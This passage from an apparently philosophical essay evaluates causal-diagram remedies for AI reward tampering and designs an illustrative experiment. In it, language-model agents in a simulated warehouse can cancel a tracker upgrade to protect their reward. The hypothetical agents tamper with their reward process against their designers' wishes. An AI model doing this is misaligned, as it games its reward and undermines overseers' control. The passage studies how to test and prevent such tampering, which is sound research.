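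Unification is another possible contribution, if Everitt is right that nearly all the remedies work by removing an unwanted path. The philosopher Marc Lange's worry about arbitrary conjunctions helps to distinguish a real unification from a list of separate claims under one heading. In an arbitrary conjunction, evidence for one part gives no support to the rest. If I confirm that the sun contains helium, I learn nothing about whether 17 is prime, even if I put both claims in one sentence.

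The remedies pass this test to some extent. They share a theorem and the assumption that training teaches an agent to do what its objective favours. So when a short-sighted agent leaves a camera alone, there is some reason to expect that a feed with no incentive to change its users' tastes would change them less. The support is limited because the assumption can hold for one algorithm and fail for another, as it did for uncorrected decoupled Q-learning.

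Stating assumptions earns a different kind of credit. A designer who knows that a remedy requires a private reward function can check whether anyone else can read that function. Stated assumptions also make the theory easier to refute, because a critic knows which conditions to satisfy before looking for a failure. Popper would have counted that as an improvement even if no experiment followed.

As for suggesting designs, the record is mixed, because the path-specific agent owes more to the diagrams than decoupled approval or MONA does.

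This bears on whether anyone should work on the analyses, though it doesn't show that they are true. The philosopher Philip Kitcher argued in 1990 that a scientific community can do better if some of its members pursue the less promising approach. Michael Strevens argued in 2003 that science encourages this by crediting a discovery to whoever makes it first, which may lead a researcher to prefer a field with few competitors.

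Suppose ten researchers want to prevent reward tampering. If all ten use the leading approach, they have a 60 per cent chance of success. If two of them switch to a minority approach, those two have a 20 per cent chance, and the other eight still have a 58 per cent chance because the last few people on a large project add little. If the two approaches succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.42 × 0.8, or about 66 per cent. The community therefore gains by supporting an approach that will probably fail, even if that approach hasn't yet made a unique prediction.

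The gain depends on the approaches differing. If the diagrams only restate the leading approach, they will tend to fail whenever it fails. In the extreme case where the two researchers could succeed only if the other eight did, the chance of success falls to 58 per cent, and the community would have done better to keep all ten on the leading approach. The charge that the diagrams add nothing new is therefore also an argument against funding them. A good reply would have to show that they lead researchers to try things they otherwise wouldn't.

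Lakatos said that we must treat new research programmes leniently, because they may take decades to produce new facts. Researchers have used causal influence diagrams to analyse AI incentives since 2019. Seven years is not long by that standard, but an experiment on trained agents takes weeks or months, so it is reasonable to ask for one.

### A test of one missing path

The claims about an agent's model of the world are the most likely to yield a distinctive prediction, because they have no close predecessor. An experiment could test a version of them. The figures are again illustrative.

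A language-model agent sorts parcels in a simulated warehouse. A separate tracking program estimates where each parcel is, and the reward program uses those estimates to set the agent's reward. Halfway through each run, the designers install a more accurate tracker that lists its estimates in a different order. The reward program misreads the new list and gives no reward from then on. The agent can prevent this by cancelling the installation on a settings page that it never needs for its work. The designers want the new tracker, so cancelling counts as tampering.

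Good work earns 10 points in each half, and cancelling loses the agent 1 point because it takes time. An agent that leaves the settings alone receives 10 + 0 = 10 points, and one that cancels receives 10 + 10 − 1 = 19. The experimenters train three groups of agents, each with a different method of crediting what the agent does in the first half.

| Group | Source of the credit | Credit for cancelling | Credit for leaving the settings alone |
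|---|---|---|---|
| Path intact | The rewards in the real run | 19 | 10 |
| Path cut | A simulated second half that always keeps the old tracker | 19 | 20 |
| Handicapped, path intact | The rewards in the real run, plus random noise | 19 on average | 10 on average |

In the path-cut group, cancelling still raises the reward the agent sees from 10 to 19. But it no longer improves the agent's credit, because the simulation keeps the old tracker whether or not the agent cancels.

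Credit from a simulation may be less accurate than credit from the real run, so the path-cut agents may learn less well. The experimenters control for this with the handicapped group, adding noise until its agents sort parcels only as well as the path-cut agents do in a warehouse where nobody replaces the tracker. If the path-cut agents then cancel less often than the handicapped ones, poor learning can't be the reason.

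All three groups start from copies of one model that already cancels in half its runs. Otherwise an agent might leave the settings alone only because it had never discovered them.

#### What to publish first

Before training starts, the experimenters publish the diagram, the definition of tampering, and the result that would count against their prediction. Worrall's chapter *Philosophy of Science* explains why this is necessary. The physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out that no theory has observable consequences without further assumptions. Predicting a planet's position requires Newton's laws, but also assumptions about the masses of other bodies and how the atmosphere bends light. If the prediction fails, at least one of these laws or assumptions is false, and we can't tell which by logic alone.

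The warehouse prediction also assumes that the diagram includes every relevant path, that the agents know how to cancel, and that they have learned to pursue what training credits. The experimenters can check each assumption separately. They can replay the same first half with and without a cancellation and confirm that the credit differs only by the 1 point deducted for cancelling. They can tell each agent to cancel and see whether it succeeds. They can also start rewarding a harmless detail, such as the order in which the agent sorts parcels, and see whether its behaviour changes to match. If all these checks succeed and the prediction still fails, a defender who claims that an arrow is missing from the diagram has to find it in the code and use it to predict something new.

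Publishing a prediction can also tempt experimenters to make the data fit it. Dellsén (2021), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, argues that data are less likely to have been manipulated if a scientist fitted the theory to them afterwards. Mayo also thinks we should be as wary of experimenters who know what a theory predicts as of theorists who know the data. Here, the people who set the noise and decide when to stop training could unintentionally bias the result, so they should do both before anyone looks at how often the agents cancel.

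Finally, the experimenters give the training code to engineers who haven't seen the diagram, and the set-up to people who know only the older arguments, and ask both groups for written forecasts. An engineer could reach the causal forecast without the diagram by working out the credits in the table. The experimenters can then compare the forecasts to see whether the prediction is distinctive, instead of arguing about it.

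| Forecast | Path intact | Path cut | Handicapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents do what improves their credit | 80% | 5% | 60% |
| Agents pursue the reward they see, and weak learners do so less well | 80% | 60% | 60% |
| Cancelling is a habit that this training barely changes | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Each percentage is the share of test runs in which the agent cancels. The diagram supports only the 5 per cent figure, which allows for mistakes. Predicting the 80 and 60 per cent figures also requires knowing the rewards and guessing how well the agents learn.

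#### How many agents to train

The experimenters need many separately trained agents, because agents with the same training might behave differently. Even 200 test runs of a single agent would reveal little about the training method. Suppose they train 20 agents per group, and the cancellation rate varies between agents with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. The standard error is then 15/√20, or about 3.4 points, for each group's average and about 4.7 points for the difference between two groups. The causal forecast implies a gap of 55 points between the path-cut and handicapped groups, which would be easy to detect. With only two agents per group, as for most of the figures from the REALab apple task, the standard error of the difference would be 15 points.

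Measuring a low rate to the same relative precision as a high one takes more test runs. According to lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University, the relative error of a small proportion p measured on n samples is about 1/√(np). For an agent that cancels 5 per cent of the time, 200 runs give a relative error of about 32 per cent, so its measured rate could easily be 3 or 7 per cent. That many runs can distinguish 5 from 60 per cent, but they wouldn't show whether one remedy leaves half as much tampering as another. With 2,000 runs, the relative error falls to 10 per cent.

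The experimenters could count the prediction as successful if the path-cut agents cancel in at most 15 per cent of runs and at least 30 percentage points less often than the handicapped agents. They could count it as a failure if the path-intact agents cancel in over 70 per cent of runs and the path-cut agents' rate is within 10 points of the handicapped agents' rate. Any other result would be inconclusive. This would be a severe test in Mayo's sense, because if cutting the path made no difference, a 30-point gap would be more than six standard errors from zero and the prediction would almost certainly fail.

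#### How to read the results

| Path intact | Path cut | Handicapped | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5% | 60% | Cutting the path stopped most of the tampering, and poor learning doesn't explain it |
| 80% | 5% | 5% | Poor learning could explain the whole fall |
| 80% | 30% | 60% | The path matters, but so does something else, such as habit |
| 80% | 60% | 60% | The prediction failed |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | Training taught the agents nothing about cancelling, so the path remains untested |

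If the path-cut agents kept tampering, the failure would matter beyond the agents tested. The path-intact group would have shown that training can teach agents to cancel for the sake of reward, and the checks would have shown that the path-cut agents got no credit for cancelling. Designers who rely on removing a path would then have to explain the tampering, and they could no longer treat a correct diagram of the training process as evidence that a trained model is safe.

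How much credit the diagram earns from a successful result depends on what its users and the engineers who hadn't used it forecast. Suppose the users gave success a probability of 0.8. If the engineers gave it 0.1, the result favours the users by 8 to 1, and the diagram has helped them see something that competent people had missed. If the engineers gave it 0.7, the ratio is only about 1.1 to 1. The remedy would work just as well, but the engineers could have found it without the diagram.
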